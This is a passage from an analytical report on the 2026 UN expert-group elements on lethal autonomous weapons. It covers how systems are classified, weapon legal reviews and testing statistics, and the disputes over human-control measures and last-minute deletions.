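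When the chair explained the exception on 4 September, he mentioned only who had determined the targets. By that explanation, it does not matter how long ago the decision was made, so Brazil's concern is left to the ordinary rules on precautions.

### Six systems

The results below follow the chair's recorded reading. A government that rejects his reading could reach different ones.

| System | Does paragraph 25 cover it? | Would states disagree? |
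|---|---|---|
| Landmine with a pressure plate | Probably not | Yes |
| Ship's missile defence in automatic mode | Yes | Yes |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | Yes, if it chooses the radar | Yes, about long searches for a chosen radar |
| Drone that keeps its lock after losing its link | No, if it can only follow the chosen target | Yes, if it can find a new one |
| Target-list generator | No | Little, unless approval is a formality |
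| Network that assigns targets to weapons | Yes, if it can attack without a person | Yes, about which parts belong to it |

A landmine can kill without human intervention, but its pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a cow, so it is a stretch to say that it identifies or selects anything. Supporters of including mines could reply that a mine selects whatever steps on it, and Chile stressed that the paragraph is not restricted to systems with AI. The United Kingdom and India resisted wording that might cover mines or other trigger-based weapons, and China wants to exclude old weapons that existing law regulates. The case for calling a mine an autonomous weapon is much stronger if it uses sensors to let trucks pass and detonate only when it detects a tank.

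Mines also have their own rules in a CCW protocol and in the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which binds only the states that joined it. The ICRC borrowed the treaty's wording, "presence, proximity or contact", for its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The missile defence is easier to classify under the text, but including it is more awkward politically. In automatic mode it detects incoming missiles, picks one and fires within seconds. The crew has chosen a class of targets, so the exception does not apply. The system counts even though the missile has nobody aboard, because the gun is capable of killing a person. Czechia asked the group not to automatically cover such defences, air defences or the systems that protect vehicles from rockets. Norway saw no harm in covering them, because they raise no particular worries about human control. Inclusion has little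 effect on a navy as long as the elements are not binding, so Czechia's concern is about what a later treaty might require.

If the crew turns off the automatic mode and picks each target missile itself, the exception seems to apply, even though the gun is just as capable as before. This is because the main sentence depends on what a system can do, while the exception depends on what people did in a particular attack. The same gun could therefore be an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in the next. For procurement and testing, it makes sense to classify a system by the most autonomous mode the crew can switch on.

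The loitering munition is essentially the same case as the Dutch and Turkish drone. If the operator gives it an area and a type of radar, it chooses which radar to strike and is an autonomous weapon, even though its intended target is a machine. If officers have located a particular radar and send the munition to destroy it, the exception applies. Brazil and Pakistan would still worry if the munition circled for a day before striking. Pakistan described a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period as the clearest case of what the group was set up to discuss.

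Suppose next that an operator picks out an armoured vehicle on a video screen, the enemy jams the radio link, and the drone follows the vehicle and hits it. A person determined the specific target, so the drone falls outside paragraph 25, much as a fire-and-forget missile does. But if the vehicle disappears behind a building and the software can look for another one that resembles it, the machine may be selecting a target itself. States that emphasise capability would count the drone as an autonomous weapon from the start, whereas others would say that the operator had already made the decision. A buyer first needs to know what the software does when it loses the target, and the manufacturer should be able to explain this.

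A target-list generator proposes people or buildings to attack. It has no weapon and cannot engage anything, so on its own it is a decision-support system. If a person decides on each strike, the generator and the strike aircraft together are not an autonomous weapon either. However, the paragraph sets no minimum standard for human intervention, so even approval without review formally counts. Whether the person really verified the target is a separate question, which also arises with the list generators that armed forces already use.

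The last system connects sensors and weapons across a whole front. When a target appears, it works out which gun or drone should attack. Choosing a weapon is not one of the three functions, so the network is not an autonomous weapon if an officer has chosen the target and the software only finds the best gun for it. If an officer has to approve each attack, the network is a decision-support system. It becomes an autonomous weapon when it can also choose the target and pass the order to a weapon that fires without anyone's approval. States would then disagree about how much of the network counts as part of the weapon. Under Sari's literal reading, a distant radar might belong to the weapon in one attack and not in the next, while Israel would count only components integral to the weapon.

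### Rules for systems that fall outside

A system outside paragraph 25 is still subject to the law of war. France told the GGE that leaving a system out of the characterisation creates no legal void, and the chair agreed. An officer who uses a system's target list therefore has the same duties as one who uses a list an analyst wrote by hand. Treaties on particular weapons also still apply.

The more specific guidance in the elements, such as the measures on human control and testing, does not cover an excluded system. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly so that it would not imply an exemption from otherwise relevant safeguards. An army with a borderline system can apply the guidance anyway, and probably should, since the risk to civilians does not depend on how the system is classified.

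Sub-paragraph (c) also leaves room to change the characterisation later, which is why several delegations accepted wording they disliked. Norway warned that a narrow text would be hard to widen, and that it is easier to start broad and add exceptions later.

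## Reviewing and testing a weapon before use

The Dutch officials who want to buy the radar-hunting drone must have it legally reviewed whether or not it counts as an autonomous weapon, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers every new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Under the article, each state decides who carries out the review, what evidence they need and whether anyone outside the government sees the result.

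### How a review proceeds

Reviewers begin by describing the weapon and its intended use. For an artillery shell, they need the warhead, range and accuracy. For a drone that uses software to recognise and attack vehicles, they also need to know which vehicles the software was trained to recognise, the confidence level it must reach before the drone attacks, how long the drone can search, what it does if it loses its radio link, and where the army plans to use it. The drone poses far more problems over a suburb than over an empty shore, so a review based on a vague description is of little use.

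The state next checks whether customary law or a treaty it has joined bans the weapon. No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class, so for the drone this step mostly concerns its parts. CCW protocols forbid lasers designed to blind people permanently and weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. If the drone scattered small bomblets, the Netherlands would probably have to reject it under the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which Turkey has not joined.

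Reviewers then turn to the general bans. One forbids weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries worse than the military purpose requires. That depends mainly on the warhead, and AI changes little. The ban on indiscriminate weapons is much harder to apply, because reviewers must determine whether the drone can tell a radar vehicle from other vehicles and whether its user can limit its effects. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibited, in all circumstances, autonomous weapons that are "inherently indiscriminate". It also prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit in the circumstances of that use. A drone could satisfy both provisions in a desert but violate the second in a town.

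For that reason, a useful review often produces a set of conditions. The Dutch might approve the drone only for areas without civilian vehicles that carry masts, for searches of at most 30 minutes, and in weather they have tested it in. These conditions have to reach the people who launch the drone, through manuals, training or limits in the software. Approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so the commander still has to apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions each time.

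If a weapon changes, the reviewers have to check whether their earlier conclusion still holds. Software could change every week, whereas a shell might change once in ten years.

### Who holds reviews, and what they publish

Sweden and the United States set up review procedures in 1974, before the Protocol existed, and the United States still reviews its weapons although it has not ratified the Protocol. Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom are also known to hold reviews. Even counting others, only a small minority of the Protocol's 175 parties are known to do so. Ukraine told the GGE on 2 September 2026 that some states outside the Protocol have effective procedures while some parties have none, according to the UN's automatic transcript. It called reviews "an emerging standard of international law", which is more cautious than saying that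 customary law already requires them.

Governments have become somewhat more willing to compare their review methods. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024 to discuss reviews of autonomous weapons. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the national practices that government experts presented at a further meeting in Geneva in March 2025. The United Kingdom told the GGE that the provision on reviews was particularly valuable for encouraging such voluntary exchanges.

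Exchanges of this kind concern procedure. The review of a particular weapon normally stays secret, partly because it describes what the weapon cannot do, which would help an enemy. That is a good reason to withhold test results, but a weaker one to withhold the review's date, the software version it covered or the general type of terrain in the tests. An outsider could learn a lot from those three facts.

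### What AI makes hard

An engineer can calculate where a shell will land from its weight, speed and shape. But software that recognizes radar vehicles for a drone is trained on thousands of example images, and nobody can tell from the code which features it uses. If most of those images showed radars on bare ground, the software may have learned to rely partly on the ground, and the design documents would not reveal this. Reviewers therefore depend on tests more than they usually do for older weapons.

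Reviewers may also lack access to the training data. Turkey said on 4 September that nothing in the GGE's report requires states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Suppliers have commercial reasons to keep both secret. But the Netherlands has the same duty under Article 36 even when a seller withholds this information, so it should ask for the data, or for the right to run independent tests, before signing the contract.

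It can be hard to tell which software updates require a new legal review. A patch to the battery software should not matter legally, but retraining the recognition model might. Between these are changes whose effects nobody can predict, because new training can improve a model on one kind of vehicle and make it worse on another. An army therefore has to run tests to find out whether an update needs a review. One practical approach is to test every new version on the same set of difficult cases and send the weapon back to the lawyers if the results change. The set needs new cases from time to time, or developers will tune the software to pass it.

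Armies sometimes choose targets with software they bought for another purpose. Suppose an intelligence unit licenses a commercial program that counts vehicles in satellite images, and a year later officers use its output to choose targets. Lawyers never reviewed the program because the army didn't buy it as a weapon. Lawyers also disagree about whether a decision-support system counts as a "means or method of warfare". It is safer to review such software when the army first connects it to targeting, because its errors can kill people from then on.

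During procurement, armed forces normally hold legal reviews and check that a system works. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) makes this point in a notice for a March 2026 briefing, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), and adds that states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster. Faster procurement need not weaken reviews, but it leaves less time for testing, such as winter tests when a contract is signed in spring.

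### What the 2026 elements ask for

Paragraphs 37 to 40 of the elements cover reviews, modifications, testing and bias. Turkey's list of "must" provisions includes paragraph 37, on reviews, but not the other three. This suggests that those three are recommendations, though Turkey did not present the list as complete.

The provision on reviews closely follows Article 36. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, which observed the talks, defended "must", arguing that most states are already legally obliged to conduct reviews. The draft then added a duty to review changes to existing autonomous weapons, and the dispute was about how big a change has to be to require a review. The December draft covered modifications with a "significant" impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. The coalition Stop Killer Robots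 asked in *Box IV* (2026), its March statement to the GGE, for "significant" to be deleted because it invited permissive readings. A later draft referred to "substantial" changes. The United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said was more familiar to people who conduct legal reviews. On 3 September the chair told delegations that he now used "material" throughout the text, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

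Some threshold is necessary, because without one a force would have to delay an urgent security patch for legal review. However, the word "material" still lets the force that wants an update decide whether the update is significant enough to need review.

The December draft recommended "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. The July 2026 draft referred to "realistic and variable" environments, which the ICRC called essential to meaningful human control. By 2 September, the chair's suggested wording omitted both adjectives. Australia and Mexico wanted "realistic" restored, and Utrecht University warned that without "variable" a state could test a weapon in a few environments unlike those where it would use the weapon. The ICRC proposed "representative" instead. Spain would have accepted a reference to testing and evaluation alone, while the United Kingdom wanted simulations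 only where necessary, since a state might establish performance by other means.

The British point is fair, because live trials can be better evidence than simulations. But testers need representative conditions whichever method they use.

After the adoption, the chair said the whole group of measures rested on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting for the review conference. He had explained on 3 September that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, so the text would ensure only that they could. A force might therefore meet the requirement by providing a good manual, even if the crew never read it. The adopted text also does not refer to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch, although developers choose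 the training data at those stages.

The provisions on bias first recommended preventing and reducing unintended bias, including in data sets, "as much as possible". Peru wanted the wording "to the extent feasible", while Ukraine wanted a firm "must", arguing that the law already requires reducing bias as a precaution. Stop Killer Robots had already argued in its March statement that states can reduce bias but cannot eliminate it, and that in weapons that target people, the remaining errors would fall on groups that already suffer discrimination.

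Bias also matters for weapons that target vehicles, and an average error rate can hide it. Suppose testers show the drone 1,000 civilian vehicles, including 50 television vans with masts, and it mistakes five of the vans for radars but makes no other errors. Its overall error rate is 0.5 per cent, but its error rate for television vans is 10 per cent. A reviewer needs the results for each type of vehicle to see this. The elements also address automation bias, which concerns the people who use a system.

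### Predictable, reliable, explainable, traceable

Earlier drafts required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These words were deleted in the final days because states including Russia and the United States objected. Much of the argument was about what the words mean.

In ordinary technical use, a system is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do in given conditions, and reliable if it keeps performing its task properly. It is explainable if someone can explain why it produced a particular output. "Traceable" caused the most confusion. Some delegations linked it with responsibility, but the United Kingdom pointed out that the word generally refers to reconstructing a system's history, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and suggested that "explainable" was enough.

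A weapon can have some of these properties without the others. A simple program that attacks any metal object longer than six metres is predictable and easy to explain, but it would also attack buses. A neural network might recognise radars correctly in 999 cases out of 1,000 without anyone being able to explain the one it got wrong.

Critics objected that the four words are not terms of IHL and have no agreed interpretation. Several states, including Australia, France, Japan and Singapore, proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently" before them. Australia explained that the aim was to know enough to exercise human judgement and comply with the law. The change would have answered the complaint that no weapon is perfectly predictable, but it would not have settled how much predictability is enough, a question the United Arab Emirates raised repeatedly.

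Utrecht University gave the best answer to the claim that the words have nothing to do with existing law. It argued that commanders cannot weigh expected civilian harm or take precautions unless they can foresee the effects of an attack, so both duties implicitly require predictability. It also argued that most of the substance already appeared elsewhere in the text. Paragraph 32, for instance, prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate, and Turkey's list shows that the paragraph was kept.

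On that view, the deletion weakened predictability least and traceability most, since Utrecht found traceability least represented in the rest of the text. Utrecht proposed a separate sentence recommending that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct what a weapon did. An army can keep such logs without waiting for an agreement in Geneva, and without them it will have trouble even counting its weapon's errors.

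### What 300 clean tests prove

The drone could complete 300 trials without attacking the wrong object and still have a failure rate of 1 per cent. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a failure rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so a drone with this failure rate would produce a perfect record in about one test series out of 20.

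Statisticians turn this around to get an upper bound. They look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This shortcut, known as the rule of three, is accurate enough for any reasonably large number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Errors in 2,000 engagements at that rate |
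|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 60 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

The 1 per cent bound is an upper limit on the drone's failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that. If one trial fails, testers need roughly 475 trials in total, rather than 300, to show a rate below 1 per cent.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If testers fly the drone ten times in each of 30 settings, and the software always behaves the same way within a setting, they learn about as much from the 300 flights as from 30 independent trials, and the bound is close to 10 per cent.

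The choice of trials also matters. If every test has a radar in view, the results show how often the drone finds radars but reveal little about how often it attacks farm trucks. A drone on patrol might examine 50 civilian vehicles before it finds a target. With a false alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent per vehicle, the chance of at least one false alarm on that patrol is nearly 5 per cent.

Above all, the trials must resemble actual use. Suppose all 300 took place in dry, open country, but a fifth of the army's 2,000 engagements happen in snow. If the drone is wrong 30 per cent of the time in snow, it will make 120 errors there alone, six times the total implied by the table for the whole war. Another 3,000 trials in dry country would lower the calculated bound but would not prevent any of those 120 errors.

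### Recognition outside the test conditions

Large drops in performance, like the one in the invented snow example, also happen in practice. In 2021 Defense One reported that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force had described an experimental target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When it was given images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time. Its confidence scores put it at 90 per cent, so an operator who trusted them would have had no warning of the errors.

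Even much smaller changes can lower a model's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new set of test photographs for a standard image-recognition benchmark, copying the original collection method as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The models that did best on the old photographs generally also did best on the new ones, so progress on the benchmark was real, but all of their published scores were too high.

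Both results are old for AI research, and neither gives an error rate for a current weapon. Newer models are trained on far more varied images and may lose less accuracy. Reviewers should still ask for results from places, seasons and sensors that the developers did not use in training, because any model can score well in tests and do worse in unfamiliar conditions. An enemy will also try to create such conditions with paint, netting and decoys, which random trials do not imitate.

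Simulations can cheaply test the drone in varied conditions, which helps to find faults. If a simulated snowstorm confuses the drone, that is a good reason to test it in a real one. Stop Killer Robots cautions that simulations indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave, meaning systems that always respond to the same input in the same way. This is too pessimistic about finding faults, but the coalition is right to be suspicious of a clean simulated record as evidence of safety. Such a record shows only that the drone works in the simulation, which lacks whatever the programmers forgot to include.

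The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has drawn up scenarios that could help in choosing what to simulate or try in the field. Its field manual, which it previewed to delegates in March 2026, describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions for each. A reviewer could compare these scenarios with the test log to find gaps. If the army cannot fill a gap in time, it can approve the drone only for the conditions it has tested, provided that the people who launch it can tell when those conditions no longer hold.

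## Setting human control over an autonomous weapon

A legal review can clear the radar-hunting drone for open country and short searches, but someone then has to keep it within those conditions. Suppose an officer chooses a search area and launches the drone. Ten minutes later the enemy jams its radio link, and an hour after that the drone finds and destroys a radar vehicle. Governments disagree about whether the officer controlled that attack, and they have spent more than ten years looking for wording that would settle the question.

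### Four phrases

"Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' phrase, and Belgium says that many governments, including its own, started from it. The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* argued in 2016 that people should control individual attacks. The officer never chose that vehicle, so fails that test. But others read the phrase much more loosely. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a Dutch approach under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the operation, as the officer did. They object that planning helps little with unexpected targets, and that this approach leaves the weapon unrestrained after launch, possibly among civilians. They also reject the opposite extreme, a single strict procedure for every weapon and use.

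The American phrase, from Directive 3000.09, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement is easier to show than control, because an officer who decides carefully before launching a drone has exercised judgement even if nobody can stop the drone afterwards. The United States has consistently opposed both "meaningful human control" and the "context-appropriate" formula as fixed standards, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

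The December 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. It calls for both judgement and control, but how much of each depends on the surroundings, so an officer's supervision of a weapon might meet the standard over a desert but not over a suburb. Sri Lanka worried that armies could invoke the context to lower the standard during combat.

The 2026 elements use "control and human judgment", reversing the order of "human judgment and control". The change took up much of the debate on 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Israel supported it because "human judgment and control", read as a single idea, suggests that a person supervises the weapon throughout its operation. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs. Pakistan saw a danger in this, because if only the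 judgment is human, a government can claim that the weapon's own software supplies the control. Norway said that "human judgment and control" was already "a major concession", and that it would accept the reversed order only as part of a package with concrete measures.

The more important dispute was about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's draft of that day, people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Norway and Pakistan objected that this would always make a decision before launch sufficient. Norway pointed to the duty of constant care in Article 57, which requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan argued that a diligent commander would meet the draft's condition even with no means of restraining the weapon.

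Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation". Singapore replied that air defences face threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that Ireland's wording did not require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon when the law requires one.

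They were partly talking about different weapons. Nobody can usefully intervene in a two-second interception, but during a two-hour search a ceasefire may begin or refugees may arrive. Requiring more ability to intervene the longer a weapon operates would make sense, but it would not settle what to do when the enemy cuts its communications link.

### What the measures do

Commanders cannot act on a phrase about human control alone, so control in practice consists of the measures that accompany it. SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC took this approach early, with a June 2019 workshop in Stockholm on the type and degree of control that armed forces need in practice. By 2026 the GGE's drafts contained four main measures.

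The first measure is a responsible chain of command, which requires an identifiable person to authorise a weapon's use and consider the law before it goes into action. Armies already have chains of command, so this requires little change, although a request that goes up two levels takes time. The measure can fail if the officer who signs knows too little about the weapon, or if the officer who launches it goes off duty and the replacement doesn't know it is still flying. In the December draft, the measure included a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. China wanted to cut the reference to those functions and called "responsible" a subjective term. The United States instead proposed an assessment of the expected effects, including civilian deaths and damage, which is arguably more useful to a commander than a general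 instruction to assess legal obligations.

The next step is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These limits keep the weapon away from civilians and stop it from relying on old information. However, mobile targets can leave the area or appear after the time has run out, so the army needs better intelligence before each launch. China found limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive and wanted to mention only types of targets. The ICRC replied to such concerns that the measures contain no thresholds, such as a maximum area. That makes them easier to accept, but also lets a commander comply on paper by setting a whole province as the area. An area limit can also fail if the enemy falsifies satellite navigation signals, because a drone may then leave its area while its instruments show it inside.

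The third measure prohibits the weapon from changing its mission parameters without human involvement. This stops a drone that finds nothing from widening its search or adding a new type of target. The December draft specifically mentioned changes through machine learning during the operation. The restriction also means losing some opportunities to attack, for example when a radar has moved 300 metres outside the permitted area.

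Israel wanted to prohibit changes only if they were made "in a way that would violate IHL", because a system can lawfully update itself within constraints that people set earlier. But the software would then have to determine, in flight, whether its own change was lawful. Turkey took a narrower position, stating for the record that the measure allows autonomous functions within parameters a person has already authorised, including navigation and self-protection, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. This is reasonable for navigation, such as steering around a hill. Self-protection is more worrying, because a drone allowed to defend itself could attack something nobody sent it to attack.

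A commander can defeat the measure by setting parameters so broad that the weapon never needs to change them. Belgium also objected that the draft required approval by "a human", who could be an employee of the manufacturer, and asked that the approval come from a person operating the system.

The fourth measure is the ability to deactivate the weapon in time. It lets people stop an attack when soldiers surrender, civilians arrive or the war ends. But a recall signal needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam, trace or try to imitate. Someone also has to know when to send the signal, which is hard if the drone can receive signals but transmits nothing back. The December draft used "and/or" to allow self-destruction or self-deactivation as alternatives to deactivation by people. A drone that destroys itself after two hours would therefore have complied, even if nobody could call it off before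 then.

The United States objected to the words "in a timely manner" because IHL sets no general time limits on weapons. Following the CCW's protocol on mines, it suggested neutralising a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. That would not help if a school bus entered the area while the drone was still hunting radars, but the United States also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible". The strength of this proposal depends on whether feasibility is judged during the attack or when the army buys the weapon. Recalling a drone that has no receiver is infeasible during the attack, even though the army could have bought one with a receiver.

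States never agreed on whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC said that every measure is required, though the details vary from case to case. Canada and Australia would not accept that, and Israel regarded the measures as examples. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. This wording also lets two governments accept the same paragraph and equip their drones very differently.

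### How area and time change the risk

Limits on area and time have an effect that anyone can estimate. Suppose a munition searches 10 square kilometres for two hours. In each square kilometre, 30 civilian vehicles pass every hour, and the chance that the munition wrongly attacks any one of them is 1 in 10,000. Then

expected wrongful attacks = area × hours × vehicles per hour × chance of error

or 10 × 2 × 30 × 1/10,000 = 0.06 per sortie. In 100 sorties the army should expect six wrongful attacks. Searching 2 square kilometres for half an hour reduces this to 0.3.

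| Search | Civilian vehicles per sortie | Expected wrongful attacks in 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for 2 hours | 600 | 6 |
| 10 km² for half an hour | 150 | 1.5 |
| 2 km² for 2 hours | 120 | 1.2 |
| 2 km² for half an hour | 30 | 0.3 |
| 10 km² for 2 hours at night, with a tenth of the traffic | 60 | 0.6 |

The software's error rate is the same in every row. Engineers would have to reduce it to 1 in 200,000 to get from 6 to 0.3 by improving the software alone. By the rule of three, testers would have to run the software on about 600,000 civilian vehicles without an error to demonstrate that rate. A commander can achieve the same reduction by entering two smaller numbers, and the last row shows that waiting until night can achieve nearly as much. The United States similarly asked for the measures to include adjusting the time and place of an attack as well as limiting its length and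 area.

But smaller searches find fewer radars. If the army compensates with 20 small sorties that cover the same ground for the same time, the munitions will pass the same 600 vehicles and the expected number of errors will be 0.06 again. Tight limits protect civilians only if the army uses better information to search less, or if someone checks fresh information between launches and sometimes decides against the next one.

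A limit on the number of engagements helps most when a weapon's errors come in groups. A munition that explodes on its target can attack only once, so suppose a drone with several missiles flies the large search instead. If its errors are independent, it will make two or more in roughly one sortie out of 600, and a limit of one attack would change little. But errors are often linked. Software that mistakes one water-drilling truck for a radar will probably make the same mistake with the other five in the convoy. A limit of one attack would then prevent most of the deaths, which supports Norway's argument for requiring a new authorisation after a set number of attacks.

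These results all depend on an invented error rate of 1 in 10,000. If the true rate in that area is ten times higher, all the results will be ten times higher too.

### What changed between December and September

Between the December 2025 draft text and the final report, UNODA lists a June version, a July draft, the chair's further suggestions and a revised draft of 3 September. The table shows what happened to the parts on control.

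| Subject | December 2025 draft | Result in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phrase | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Purpose | Compliance with international law, in particular IHL | Narrower; accounts differ on how much |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" as part of the chain of command | Deleted on the last day |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits | Absent from the chair's suggestions of 1 September |
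| Use only against military objects | Included | Gone by July |
| Change of mission parameters | No "significant" change without a person | Measure kept; the chair changed the threshold to "material" |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or both | No reported deletion |
| Unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring them | Removed on 3 September |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | Deleted |

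Much of the text had been removed before the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair removed the whole paragraph on manufacture and transfer and left it for possible future negotiations. He explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" in the paragraph because it is treaty language, while "should" would have weakened existing duties. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against further cuts.

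On 4 September the chair suspended the formal meeting, stopped the clock and sent delegates to a smaller room at 7.30 pm. According to Human Rights Watch, the group finished in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is the 4th. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) summarises a later *Washington Post* report that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the document. UN staff had switched off the cameras and observers had left the room. Each of the two countries had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many others had. The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions.

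It named three deletions:

- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way
- the duty to take ethical considerations into account
- a provision that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch says that references to explainability and traceability, to design and development, and to international law beyond IHL were also cut, but it does not date each cut. The removal of references to wider international law had begun by 3 September, when the chair adopted language from the CCW's preamble. According to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting, he later presented the final report and said that control serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Norway had understood that phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war. If the chair described the text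 accurately, it is slightly broader than Human Rights Watch suggests.

The December draft does not use the words "predictable" or "reliable", though it partly covers predictability by asking that users be able to adequately anticipate the weapon's effects. Both words were added later and were in the July version, but were removed on the last day. On 2 September, Mexico had welcomed predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control, according to the UN transcript.

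The deletion about reviewing targets is the hardest to assess because no sentence in the December draft matches the newspaper's description. The closest is the human assessment of legal obligations mentioned above. If the deleted provision required a person to check every individual target, it would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons, because a weapon that needs such a check is no longer autonomous under paragraph 25. If it only required a person to check the types of target before launch, it was a modest safeguard and there was little reason to remove it. Reviewing the output of decision-support systems is a separate matter that the elements do not regulate.

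The United States had given some warning of its objections. Its delegate said on 3 September that the remaining work was largely "a technical exercise" to ensure that the text stated legal principles accurately and marked everything else as not law. Deleting predictability and ethics fits that aim, because neither is a legal term in IHL. But the group could also have kept them with a "should", as it did with other recommendations. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental.

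### Where the positions differ

The ICRC proposes new rules that are stricter than its reading of current law. It told the GGE that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Its proposed rules would prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. The first prohibition, on weapons with unpredictable effects, is essentially in the elements already.

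The second ban proposed by the ICRC is on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover any weapon that a person's presence sets off, and any weapon whose "target profile" represents people. The ICRC cites the danger to wounded and surrendering soldiers, as well as risks outside the battlefield. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups and criminals might obtain or modify them. The ICRC's arguments about surrender and proliferation would apply even to sentry guns on an empty, fenced stretch of border, though an army could object to banning them where they put no civilian at risk.

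The ICRC would restrict the autonomous weapons it does not want banned to targets that are military by nature. This limit would help the officer with the jammed drone more than any of the four phrases, because a military radar identified at dawn will almost certainly still be a military radar at noon.

The United States also focuses on effects. It said that the rules on attack always require a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and measures that limit civilian harm. It wanted to strengthen one measure, arguing that people must limit the effects when the law requires it, not just be able to. It disagrees with the ICRC mainly about the ability to deactivate a weapon or intervene in its operation, which it considers necessary only where feasible, and about any prohibition that goes beyond existing law.

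Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, with good reason, since a ship's missile defence and a loitering munition need different controls. But without a common minimum, outsiders can criticise a state only for breaking its own rules, which they may never have seen.

The wording a government prefers is a poor guide to the measures it will accept, as China's position shows. China called human control the core of the paragraph, considered judgement part of control and was willing to return to the stronger "human judgment and control". Yet it wanted to delete or loosen most of the measures that specify what human control requires. It argued that because battlefields vary, the test should be whether an attack respects the principles of IHL, whatever method is used. Turkey likewise accepted the references to control on the understanding that they add nothing to existing IHL.

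The campaigners cared most about the measures. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep all four and to attach the word "human" to both judgement and control. She said that anything weaker than the draft would undo years of progress. After the deletions, her organisation still called the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. However, her colleague Verity Coyle told the *Washington Post* that the cuts could mean "machines can make life‑and‑death decisions without human control", as quoted in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). This overstates the legal effect, because the rules on attack still bind whoever launches the weapon, but it is a fair warning about what an army might do if it treats the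 elements as the limit of its duties.

### Sparing civilians, and jamming

Russia and the United States both argue that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, because a drone that examines a vehicle from close range before attacking may well kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage on the same coordinates. Finland pointed out another advantage, which is that a weapon's onboard software can abort an attack when it is too late for a person to do so.

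The drone may do well compared with artillery but worse than the same drone with a person watching its camera. The number of attacks also matters. If autonomy halves the civilian harm per attack but makes attacks cheap enough that the army carries out three times as many, total harm rises by half. Neither government gave the GGE the error rates needed to settle the question. Even a very accurate weapon makes fewer mistakes in a small area than in a large one, so its accuracy is no reason to drop limits on area and time.

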